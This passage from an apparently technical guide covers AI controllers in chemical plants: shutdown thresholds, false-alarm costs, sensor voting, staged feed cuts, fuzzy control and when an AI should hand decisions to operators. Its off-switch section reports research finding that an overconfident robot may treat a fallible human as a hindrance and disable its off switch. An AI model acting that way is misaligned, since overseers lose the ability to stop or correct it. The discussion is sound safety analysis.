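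Hazardous plants are at the other end of the scale. Suppose a false shutdown costs $1 million in lost production and a missed hazard costs $500 million. The threshold is then 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. An AI that is 99.7 per cent sure the probe is at fault should still shut the feed, because the remaining 0.3 per cent chance of a real hazard is above the threshold.

Strictly, M is how much more a missed hazard costs than one the AI stops in time, since shutting down for a real hazard also loses a batch. At these figures, the cost of that batch is negligible. The estimate of M doesn't have to be very accurate, since an accident cost of $300 million gives a threshold of 0.33 per cent and $700 million gives 0.14 per cent. But the threshold should change with the state of the plant. A cooling failure does more damage when more of the tank's contents are unreacted, so the AI should then shut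 down on weaker evidence.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula needs calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated AI gives a hazard a probability of 0.2 per cent, the hazard turns out to be real about one time in 500. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks situations by danger is not enough. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a classifier needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, because the ranking is enough to decide cases on either side of it.

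Calibration is very hard at probabilities as low as 0.2 per cent. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 1 per cent. It keeps the plant running and accepts an expected loss of $5 million to avoid a shutdown that costs $1 million. The error is less than one percentage point, so a chart comparing predicted with actual frequencies would barely show it.

Finding such an error takes a lot of data. If engineers collected 1,500 occasions on which the AI gave a probability near 0.2 per cent, and none was a real hazard, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true frequency was below 0.2 per cent. At one such occasion a week, that would take nearly 30 years. A simulator is faster, but its designers decide how often hazards occur in it. Engineers could instead try many thresholds on past records and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This does not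 need calibrated probabilities, but if the records contain only two or three real hazards, the result depends mostly on luck.

The formula also gives the wrong threshold if F leaves out the danger of shutting down. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) gives human error during the investigation and restart as one reason to limit spurious trips. If each shutdown and restart has a probability r of causing an accident as costly as the missed hazard, the cost of a false shutdown rises from F to F + rM. If r is one in a thousand, that cost is $1.5 million and the threshold is 0.3 per cent. If r is one in a hundred, the cost is $6 million and the threshold is 1.2 per cent. For a boiler that heats a hospital, F should also include the harm to patients.

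A regulator may not accept the formula, because it lets an owner trade lives for production at a fixed rate, which British safety law does not quite allow. The Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above about one in a thousand a year for a worker, or one in ten thousand for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost any circumstances. Below those limits, the owner must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no exact ratio, but an owner who chose ten to one would in effect multiply M by ten, which would lower the threshold to 0.02 per cent. An owner whose plant is above the limit must reduce the risk whatever the production is worth, so the formula can only help to choose among designs that are already acceptable.

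### How caution can undermine itself

Real hazards are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real hazard, and the detector recognises 99 per cent of real hazards and 99 per cent of harmless conditions. In a million checks there are 100 real hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless checks, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are true.

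At one check per eight-hour shift, this means about eleven false alarms a year and one real hazard every nine years. If the detector checked every hour instead and its errors were independent, it would raise about 88 false alarms a year, and only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms would be true. In practice, the increase would be smaller because consecutive checks use similar readings and tend to be wrong together.

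The designer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing how strong the evidence must be before the detector raises an alarm. The table uses the illustrative costs above to show the results for 10,000 checks that include one real hazard. It assumes that the AI shuts down at every alarm and that the detector's scores for harmless and dangerous conditions follow two bell curves of equal width.

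| Real hazards caught | False shutdowns | Share of shutdowns that are genuine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 590 | 0.2% | $590 million |
| 99% | 100 | 1% | $105 million |
| 95% | 15 | 6% | $38 million |
| 90% | 4 | 19% | $54 million |
| 50% | Fewer than 1 | 97% | $250 million |

The 95 per cent row shows the results for an AI that shuts down whenever the probability of a real hazard exceeds 0.2 per cent. An AI that reacts to much weaker signs costs about fifteen times as much and may not be safer. If each restart has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, its 590 false shutdowns cause 0.6 accidents on average, while its extra sensitivity prevents only about 0.05.

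Even at the cheapest setting, 94 per cent of the shutdowns are false. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips make operators lose trust in a protection function and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. If staff bypassed the AI a tenth of the time, the expected loss from missed hazards would rise by about $48 million, more than the total cost in the 95 per cent row.

### How people respond to false alarms

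Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured the effect in four experiments with 256 participants, using a simplified simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants decided whether containers of product needed reworking, with the help of an alarm, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals. The alarm always caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. Participants practised on 100 containers and then learned exactly how reliable the alarm was. They lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm.

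In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. Those whose alarms were true 10 per cent of the time eventually responded to only about 16 per cent of them, whereas those whose alarms were true 70 or 90 per cent of the time responded to nearly all. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least nine in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to score points, because missing a true alarm was penalised the same as responding to a false one, but it would be disastrous in a plant where a miss costs 500 times as much as a false shutdown.

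The second experiment let 80 new participants open a display that showed whether an alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the arithmetic. They rarely ignored an alarm and checked almost every one, even when nine in ten were false. Participants made the right decision after 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, but after only 82 per cent when 70 per cent were true, because they more often obeyed the alarm without checking. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment with 60 people made little difference.

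Extra work did change how people responded to alarms. In the fourth experiment, 60 participants could check alarms but also had a third task, exchanging coolant in a set sequence. The twelve participants for whom only 10 per cent of alarms were true now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than nine in ten. A control room during an upset also has many alarms and a lot of other work.

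The participants were students in a short session with only a bonus payment at stake, and even the least reliable alarm was true ten times as often as the one in the calculation. Experienced staff may do better, at least when they have other information. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across the five facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

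Controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, much as participants in the second experiment could check the containers. Operators of the stirred tank can similarly check the independent readings on the override panel. If the AI's alarm is their only evidence, they are more like the first group of students and may well learn to ignore the alarm.

When operators can't check an alarm and missing a real danger would be far more serious than responding to a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots must already do this with their collision-avoidance system. When most alarms are true, the researchers would automate the response, since operators nearly always comply.

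### Voting among sensors

Additional sensors can reduce false trips without increasing the number of missed hazards. With two temperature probes, the protection system can trip when either reads high (one-out-of-two voting) or only when both do (two-out-of-two). With three, it can trip when any two read high (two-out-of-three).

Ye gives formulas for both kinds of mistake. In the simplified versions below, a is the yearly rate of unnoticed failures that would make a sensor miss a hazard, T is the time between tests in years, s is the rate of false signals from a sensor, R is the repair time, and β is the share of failures that disable all the sensors at once.

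| Voting | Probability of a missed trip | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | aT/2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (aT)²/3 + βaT/2 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | aT | 2s²R + βs |
| Two-out-of-three | (aT)² + βaT/2 | 6s²R + βs |

A sensor that fails between tests stays broken for half the test interval on average, so its average probability of being broken is aT/2, where a is the failure rate and T is the test interval. In one-out-of-two voting, the system misses a hazard only if both sensors fail, but a false signal from either one causes a trip. In two-out-of-two voting, one failed sensor can block a genuine trip, but a spurious trip requires a second false signal before the first sensor is repaired.

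Suppose each sensor is tested once a year, has a 2 per cent chance a year of failing unnoticed, gives one false signal every ten years and takes three days to repair, and that 5 per cent of failures are shared between sensors. A single sensor then misses one hazard in a hundred, the figure used earlier for the whole protection system. If hazards occur once in ten years and the costs are as before, the results are as follows.

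| Voting | Hazards missed | Time between spurious trips | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1 in 100 | 10 years | $600,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 1,600 | 5 years | $230,000 |
| Two-out-of-two | 1 in 50 | 190 years | $1,000,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 1,100 | 180 years | $50,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting costs far less than the other options here, excluding the price of the third sensor. It is slightly worse than one-out-of-two at catching hazards but causes far fewer spurious trips. IEC 61511, the main international standard for process protection systems, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate as well as a reliability target. According to Ye, engineers often overlook this requirement.

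Shared failures account for much of the remaining risk. A worked example in PTQ (2024) with the same failure rate and test interval, but no shared failures, gives about one miss in 7,500 for one-out-of-two and one in 2,500 for two-out-of-three. If 5 per cent of failures are shared, a miss with one-out-of-two becomes nearly five times as likely. The effect also depends on the voting arrangement, because two-out-of-three stops working if a shared fault disables any two of its three sensors. The method in SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore adds a correction for each arrangement. Using probes of different makes, or measuring pressure as well as temperature, lowers β, the fraction of failures that are shared.

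Voting is much less useful among AI controllers. Three copies of one model, trained on the same records and reading the same probes, would make nearly all their mistakes together, so β would be close to 1 and they would be about as likely to miss a hazard as a single copy. For the same reason, an AI that relies on the two existing temperature probes can't serve as the third vote.

### Reducing output before a trip

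An AI that can only run or stop the plant must either ignore a small suspicion or shut the plant down. A staged response lets it start with a less disruptive precaution, such as cutting the feed to a low rate, and keep the full shutdown for stronger evidence. The AI can also ask the operator, though this has its own drawbacks and delays.

The same cost comparison gives a threshold for each stage. Suppose that cutting the tank's feed unnecessarily costs $100,000, and that if the hazard is real, the cut reduces the loss from $500 million to $100 million. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

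- keep running: 500p
- cut the feed: 0.1(1 − p) + 100p
- shut down: 1 − p

At a probability of 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, cutting the feed becomes cheaper than running. Shutting down becomes the cheapest option only at about 0.9 per cent, up from 0.2 per cent. The AI therefore acts sooner than before but shuts the plant down less often. The lower threshold is even harder to calibrate than the original one, but mistakes near it cost much less.

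Nuclear plants with CANDU reactors have used staged responses for decades without AI. They can reduce power slowly (a setback) or quickly (a stepback), and they have separate shutdown systems as backup. The first stage must move the plant towards its safe state, so for the stirred tank it could be cutting the feed but not lowering the temperature.

A first stage also has to leave time for the second. In the runaway, halving the feed while waiting for more evidence would still add unreacted liquid to a tank that was losing its cooling, so the fixed trip must stay active throughout. In the drift, there are three hours to see whether a small cut works. The designer should specify what evidence allows the AI to raise the feed again, or each false suspicion may leave the plant at reduced output until someone notices.

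Alarms can also have stages. Manzey and colleagues describe likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a hazard is, and report that these improve decisions considerably when operators have no other information. An amber message at a one in 4,000 chance of a hazard and a red one at one in 100 would give the tank's operator much more information than a single alarm for both.

### Fuzzy logic in kilns and reactors

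Fuzzy logic is a method of control in which a condition can be partly true. A conventional rule might treat a temperature above 85 °C as high and anything lower as normal. A fuzzy controller gives each reading a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in overlapping categories such as "normal" and "high". It then applies every rule whose conditions are at least partly met and combines the results, so the output changes gradually instead of jumping at 85 °C.

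Cement kilns were an early industrial use of fuzzy control. A kiln is a long rotating oven that turns ground limestone and clay into lumps of clinker, and conditions in its hottest part are hard to measure or model. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper by an engineer at the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, describes a simple fuzzy controller that imitates a skilled operator. Its nine rules set the change in fuel, in litres an hour, based on two inputs. One is the amount of uncombined lime in the clinker, which is high when the kiln is too cool. The other is the trend in the torque of the motor that turns the kiln. Torque usually rises as the kiln gets hotter.

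| Free lime | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Normal | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

In the paper's example, free lime is 1.1 per cent, which counts as "high" to degree 0.85 and "normal" to degree 0.07. The torque is "steady" to degree 0.75 and "falling" to degree 0.08. Each rule applies to the smaller of its two degrees:

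- high and steady: 0.75 × 150 = 113
- high and falling: 0.08 × 300 = 24
- normal and falling: 0.07 × 150 = 11

The other six rules contribute nothing. Adding the three results gives an increase of 148 litres an hour.

A membership degree describes how well a word fits a known value, whereas a probability expresses uncertainty about something that a better measurement could settle. The free lime is known to be 1.1 per cent, and the word "high" fits that value to degree 0.85. Membership degrees also don't have to add up to 1, and those for free lime add up to 0.92. Putting a membership degree into the formula F/(F + M) would therefore be a mistake. If a fuzzy controller rates the tank's temperature as "dangerous" to degree 0.01, that does not mean there is a 1 per cent chance of a runaway.

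*Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first experiments with fuzzy control on a cement kiln to 1978 and reports that a Swedish pulp mill installed the method on a lime kiln the following year. According to UNIDO's paper, the controller was certainly no better than an experienced operator, but it could take over much of the dull routine work.

Fuzzy logic has remained in use in this industry despite newer methods. In 2001 the German firm Powitec introduced a learned, predictive controller that ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without manual intervention, and larger suppliers soon followed with similar products. World Cement's *High level control in cement production* reports that many companies have since returned to fuzzy logic as the more robust method, and use predictive models to estimate quantities they can't measure directly. Siemens, which sells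 control systems to the industry, also lists fuzzy logic among the most widespread advanced methods. Both are trade sources, and neither gives installation counts. But the division of work they describe seems sensible for the stirred tank, where a learned model could estimate the unreacted share and a short list of readable rules could determine the response.

Ruan (1997), in *Fuzzy Logic in Nuclear Engineering*, reports that a rule-based fuzzy controller regulated the power of MIT's 5-megawatt research reactor. At Fugen, a Japanese reactor that produced 165 megawatts of electricity, a fuzzy system held the water level in the steam drum better than a conventional proportional-integral controller. Engineers can read a fuzzy controller's rules, which they can't do with a large learned model, but Ruan cites work by Schildt, who argued that the rules must be few enough to give engineers a real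 chance of verifying the controller.

Even so, progress was slow. Ruan's own project at BR1, a Belgian research reactor, ran from 1995 to 1999. Safety rules made many experiments on the reactor unrealistic, so the team did part of its testing on a purpose-built water-level model, described in *Implementation of adaptive fuzzy control for a real-time control demo-model*. An inspection body eventually allowed a temporary experiment on the reactor itself. *Fuzzy control for nuclear reactor operation* (Ruan and Benítez-Read, 2005) assessed four real applications, at MIT, Fugen, BR1 and a research reactor in Mexico. The functions described at the first three were ordinary regulation of power or water level, which left the shutdown systems to work as usual.

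### Matching the method to the function

A fixed conservative rule suits a fast hazard that a simple measurement can detect, when the plant has a known safe state and missing the hazard would cause irreversible harm. If the problem is slow and the evidence ambiguous, graded judgement is a better fit, provided the AI can make small corrections that the operator can undo. For the stirred tank, decisions might be divided between the two like this.

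| Function | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on high temperature | Fixed limit, two-out-of-three voting | Minutes to act; a miss could burst the vessel |
| Blocking a trip | Fixed conditions, including a second reading | A persuasive but wrong diagnosis could remove the last automatic safeguard |
| Responding to a suspected drift | Staged feed cuts based on the AI's estimate | Three hours to act; a false cut is cheap |
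| Trimming the cooling | Regulatory control or fuzzy rules | Small, frequent and reversible corrections |
| Deciding between a faulty probe and a failing pump | AI's estimated probabilities, with independent readings for the operator | Evidence conflicts, and no single limit separates the two |
| Raising the feed after a cut | Operator's approval and a fixed rate limit | Moves the plant away from its safe state |

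Some designers will want the AI to trip the plant before the fixed limit does. This can't cause a missed trip as long as the AI can't delay or cancel the fixed-limit trip, but it will cause more false trips and therefore more risky restarts. With the illustrative figures, an AI that used the 0.2 per cent threshold and checked once a shift would cause fifteen false trips in nine years, compared with about one in 180 years from the three sensors. If the AI may only cut the feed, it can still act early on weak evidence, and each mistake costs $100,000 instead of $1 million.

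## Deciding when the AI should hand over to the operator

An AI controller with weak evidence of a hazard can also ask the operator. When the stirred tank warms by four degrees for no clear reason, the AI can pass the decision about the feed to the operator, who can send a fitter to check the cooling pump. But asking takes time and the operator may give the wrong answer, so handover is worthwhile only when the probability of a hazard falls within a certain range.

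### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining, the system should decline whenever its best answer has a probability below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions, which is to answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, the system declines when that probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

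The tank needs a more detailed version, because a missed hazard costs far more than a false shutdown and the operator can also be wrong. Take the earlier illustrative costs of $1 million for a false shutdown and $500 million for a missed hazard. Suppose also that each handover costs $20,000 in staff time, and that the operator misses 5 per cent of real hazards and shuts down needlessly in 10 per cent of false ones. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

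- keep running: 500p
- shut down: 1 − p
- hand over: 0.02 + 0.05 × 500p + 0.1(1 − p)

Handover costs less than running when p is above 0.12/475.1, or about 0.025 per cent, and less than shutting down when p is below 0.88/25.9, or about 3.4 per cent. The 0.2 per cent threshold for choosing between running and shutting down lies inside this range. If the operator never made mistakes, the range would be 0.004 to 98 per cent.

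The table gives the expected loss of each option in millions of dollars. The last column is for an operator who tends to copy the AI and so misses half of the real hazards.

| Probability of a real hazard | Keep running | Shut down | Hand over, 5% missed | Hand over, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 5.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.62 |
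| 10% | 50.00 | 0.90 | 2.61 | 25.11 |

Handover also lowers the total cost over many checks. For the detector in the earlier example, the cheapest setting without handover cost $38 million over 10,000 checks that included one real hazard. With handover between 0.025 and 3.4 per cent, the cost falls to about $20 million and false shutdowns fall from fifteen to about seven, but the operator receives about 56 false handovers. There is only a one-in-eight chance that the AI hands over the real hazard, because it usually shuts the plant down directly.

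Only about one handover in 450 is therefore genuine. At one check per shift, the operator would get about six handovers a year and a genuine one roughly every 70 years. A 5 per cent miss rate looks optimistic for an operator who sees almost nothing but false alarms.

### Asking someone who has no other evidence

If the operator misses half of the real hazards, the range in which handover is cheapest shrinks to between about 0.05 and 0.35 per cent. If the designer doesn't notice the change and keeps the original thresholds, the cost over 10,000 checks rises to about $48 million, $10 million more than with no handover. Using the narrower range brings the cost down to about $34 million, only slightly less than with no handover.

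At the 0.2 per cent threshold, where running and stopping cost the same, handover helps only if the operator's two error rates add up to less than about 98 per cent. An operator who approves nine in ten requests to keep running, whether or not the hazard is real, misses 90 per cent of real hazards and shuts down for 10 per cent of false ones. These rates add up to 100 per cent, so the operator's answers contain no information and the plant gains nothing from the $20,000 it spent on the handover.

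An operator who sees only the AI's display isn't much better placed. If the AI attributes the tank's warming to a drifting probe and shows the operator only that probe's readings, the operator's reply will mostly repeat the AI's opinion while putting a person's name on the decision. Adelard warns that designs often include people as a "liability sink", responsible for problems that the AI created and that they can't easily identify.

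The AI should hand over to someone who can check evidence it didn't use, such as a second probe or the sound of the pump. If nobody on shift can do that, the designer should remove the handover and let the AI choose whether to keep running, cut the feed or stop.

### The off-switch game

The same arithmetic underlies an argument in AI safety about why a machine would let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to serve a human but is unsure how much the human values a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off has value zero, and the action has value U, which may be negative.

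A rational human allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative given the robot's information. The robot gains nothing by disabling its off switch, because the human would press it only when stopping was better.

In the case of the tank, let the proposed action be to keep the feed on, and let the probability of a real hazard be 0.1 per cent. Compared with shutting down, keeping the feed on gains $1 million if the probe is at fault and loses $500 million if the pump is. If handover itself costs nothing, the expected gains are:

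- keep the feed on without asking: $499,000
- ask an operator who is always right: $999,000
- ask the operator who misses 5 per cent: $874,000
- ask the operator who approves nine requests in ten regardless: $449,000

The last operator makes asking worse than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve:

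gain = σ²s − |μ|C

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U, s is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If approval does not depend on U, s is zero and asking can only lose value. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

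Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. An overconfident robot can calculate that a fallible person will only hinder it.

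The off-switch game fits a chemical plant imperfectly. Its robot is uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the operator and the AI at the tank share the goal of avoiding a runaway and are uncertain about whether the pump is failing. Even a perfectly rational operator can misjudge the pump. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of further information, but a plant's AI can often read another instrument before turning to the operator. A selector relay can also disconnect the AI regardless of what it calculates, so the plant's override need not depend on the AI's incentives.

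The game is more useful as a guide to how uncertain the AI should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty. Too little uncertainty made it hard to correct, and too much made it ineffective. Designers therefore can't make an AI safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible.

### Where the uncertainty figure comes from

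A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose five networks normally put the tank's unreacted share between 4.0 and 4.4 per cent, but now give 3.1, 4.0, 4.9, 6.8 and 7.2 per cent. The average of 5.2 per cent is below the tank's 7 per cent limit, but the spread is a good reason to ask for a laboratory sample. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) also covers Monte Carlo dropout, which gets a similar spread from one network by randomly switching off parts of it on each run.

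Networks trained on the same records can all give the same wrong answer, so a small spread doesn't prove that they are right. A large spread may come from missing knowledge, which an operator can supply, for instance that someone cleaned the jacket yesterday. But it may also come from random noise in the readings, which the operator can't remove.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for missing knowledge more directly, by measuring how far the current readings are from the training records. One standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of which readings normally move together. For two readings it is

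d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

where a and b are the readings' distances from their averages in standard deviations, and r is their correlation. In the earlier example, the training records contain high feed rates only with warm summer water, so r might be 0.9. Water and feed both two standard deviations above average give a distance of about 2. The same high feed with water two standard deviations colder than average gives about 9.

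A large distance shows that the readings are unfamiliar, but not necessarily dangerous. It doesn't give a value for p, so the designer needs a separate rule, such as handing over whenever the distance exceeds 4. The detector can also miss problems that keep the readings in a familiar pattern. Adelard adds that improving the detection sometimes makes the AI's predictions less accurate.

The reject rule needs a probability, but Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is not one, which is a serious problem for the rule. Papers on the rule support this warning. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites research in which his rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate when confidence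 scores are estimated from data.

Engineers can still use the score without taking it at face value, by finding out from test records how often hazards were real at each level. But checking the lower handover threshold of 0.025 per cent would take eight times as many records as checking the 0.2 per cent threshold. At one record a week, collecting them would take about 230 years. The formulas are therefore better for comparing designs than for running the plant, where simple triggers should decide most handovers. For example, the AI could hand over whenever the two probes differ by more than two degrees or the heat balance is out by more than a set amount, however confident it is.

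### Learning when to defer

An uncertainty threshold does not account for what the operator is good at. In learning to defer, engineers train the system on both the operators' past decisions and what turned out to be true. The system might learn that operators recognise failing pumps well but are poor at spotting composition drift, and hand over only the suspected pump faults. Training requires many cases in which both the operator's decision and the truth are known, and a plant has few such records for serious hazards. If the operators had already seen the AI's advice when they decided, the records will also overstate how much the operators' judgement can add.

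A large language model doesn't seem to acquire this skill without special training. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven recent models on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, the same simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi used. Each model had to identify one of six conditions from a summary of the plant data, first alone and then with a conventional statistical classifier's answer.

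| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models given the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Ideal choice between models and classifier | 92.8% |

The classifier's help improved the models, but the plant would have done better using the classifier alone. Across all the models, the model stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where it had been wrong on its own and the classifier was right. The models accepted the classifier's mistakes much less often, in 15 of the 99 cases where they had been right on their own and the classifier was wrong. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not close the gap.

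Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, and the test involved no human operators. Even so, a model that overlooks a better answer it already has is unlikely to be good at judging when an operator, whose answer it hasn't seen, would know better. A separate rule that engineers can test should therefore decide when to hand over, at least until somebody trains and tests a model for this task.

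### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a firmer measure of uncertainty than a confidence score. It puts a range around an existing model's output and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s.

Suppose the AI estimates the tank's unreacted share, and the laboratory has measured the true share on 19 occasions that the AI did not train on. Engineers calculate the size of the AI's error each time and sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest. To allow a miss rate α with n past errors, they pick the error in position

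k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

a formula that *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses. For a 10 per cent miss rate, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the eighteenth error is 0.6 percentage points, the range is the AI's estimate plus or minus 0.6.

If the next case is like the 19 earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least an 18-in-20 chance of being no larger than the eighteenth-smallest of the earlier errors. This guarantee doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the AI to be accurate, because a less accurate AI gets a wider range.

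The designer can have the AI hand over whenever the range extends past the limit. If the AI estimates 4.8 per cent, the range is 4.2 to 5.4 per cent and the AI can carry on. If it estimates 6.6 per cent, the range reaches 7.2 per cent, which is over the limit, so the AI asks the operator.

A very low miss rate requires far more data. For a miss rate of 0.025 per cent, engineers need at least 3,999 past errors, which take nearly four years to collect at one per shift. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If the plant is abnormal 1 per cent of the time, a range that misses every abnormal case can still be right 99 per cent of the time.

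### Why upsets break the guarantee

The phrase "like the earlier ones" stands for the main assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. It means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a formal version of a stable process that is in control. During an upset, the process is no longer stable. When the cooling pump fails, for example, the tank behaves differently from how it did when the 19 samples were taken, and nothing guarantees that the AI's errors will be the same size.

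*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven public engineering datasets. Each method's ranges were supposed to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The paper tested the methods first on data similar to the training data, then on data well outside it. The harder tests included a power plant on hotter days than any in its training data and aircraft engines with an unfamiliar fault.

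On the similar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of the true values in every dataset. On the harder data, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always gave a range. Ensembles still tended to show more uncertainty where their errors were larger, but they underestimated how large those errors were. Some other methods kept their coverage only by giving ranges twice as wide as the whole spread of true values, which would be useless to an operator.

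The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, and gives no answer when too few do. Its coverage stayed close to 95 per cent on the cases it answered, but it gave no answer for 85 per cent of the harder cases. Lawal and colleagues regard this as a legitimate safety response. In a control room, the method would hand almost every decision to the operator during an upset, when the operator already faces a flood of alarms. The answers it did give were sometimes unreliable, with coverage of only 67 per cent on the few cases it answered in the concrete-strength dataset.

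The exact percentages won't carry over to a reactor, because these datasets don't record chemical accidents. But an engineer can't blame the failure on one poor method, since the benchmark found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked on the hardest data. Tuning didn't reliably help either, as improvements measured on the training conditions did not predict improvements under severe change.

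Separate calibration for different kinds of operation solves part of the problem. *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support* (2026) describes a model of an electrical generator. The model's errors grew around changes in the generator's commands, so the researchers based each range on past errors from similar events. The tank's engineers could likewise keep separate records for start-up, steady running and feed changes, but they would have no recorded errors for a fault that has never happened. Conformal ranges are therefore reasonable for deciding on handover during slow, familiar changes, while unfamiliar changes require fixed limits and independent instruments.

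### Early warning

A handover is useful only if it leaves the operator enough time to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and act. In the three-hour drift, the operator needs 60 minutes for this and has to finish by minute 135, so the AI must hand over by minute 75.

The AI should predict the unreacted share and hand over when the top of the predicted range reaches the 7 per cent limit, because waiting until the share itself is near the limit would be too late. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar safety override, which acts if the worst case within a predicted range would break a rule. Suppose the share starts at 4 per cent and rises by one point an hour, and the AI predicts it one hour ahead with a range of plus or minus 0.75 percentage points. The top of the range then reaches 7 per cent at minute 75, just in time. Predicting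 90 minutes ahead would provide another half-hour, but the range would probably be wider and the AI would hand over more often without cause.

The 12-minute runaway gives the operator much less time to respond. With the earlier illustrative times, the response comes too late three times in ten. If the operator also misses 5 per cent of the remaining hazards, the total miss rate is about 34 per cent, and handover costs less than shutting down only when the probability of a runaway is below about 0.5 per cent. Above that, the AI should stop the feed and inform the operator afterwards. The fixed trip stays active in either case.

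### What the operator receives

The operator may have been doing something else when the request arrives. Adelard lists the plant's current state, any recent changes and the conditions in which the AI was working as information that operators need for diagnosis, in terms that mean the same thing throughout the system. For the tank, a handover message could contain:

- the decision needed: keep the feed on or stop it;
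- the time left, and what will happen if nobody replies;
- both probe readings, the water flow and the actual valve positions;
- everything the AI has changed in the past hour;
- the possible causes, and a check that would tell them apart.

The AI's message to the operator should include its recent changes. If the AI has spent an hour opening the cooling valve to hold the temperature steady, an operator who sees only a normal temperature will underestimate the problem. The message should also make clear whether the AI is asking for a decision or giving up control. If it is giving up control, the plant should switch to "AI suspended" mode.

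### If nobody replies

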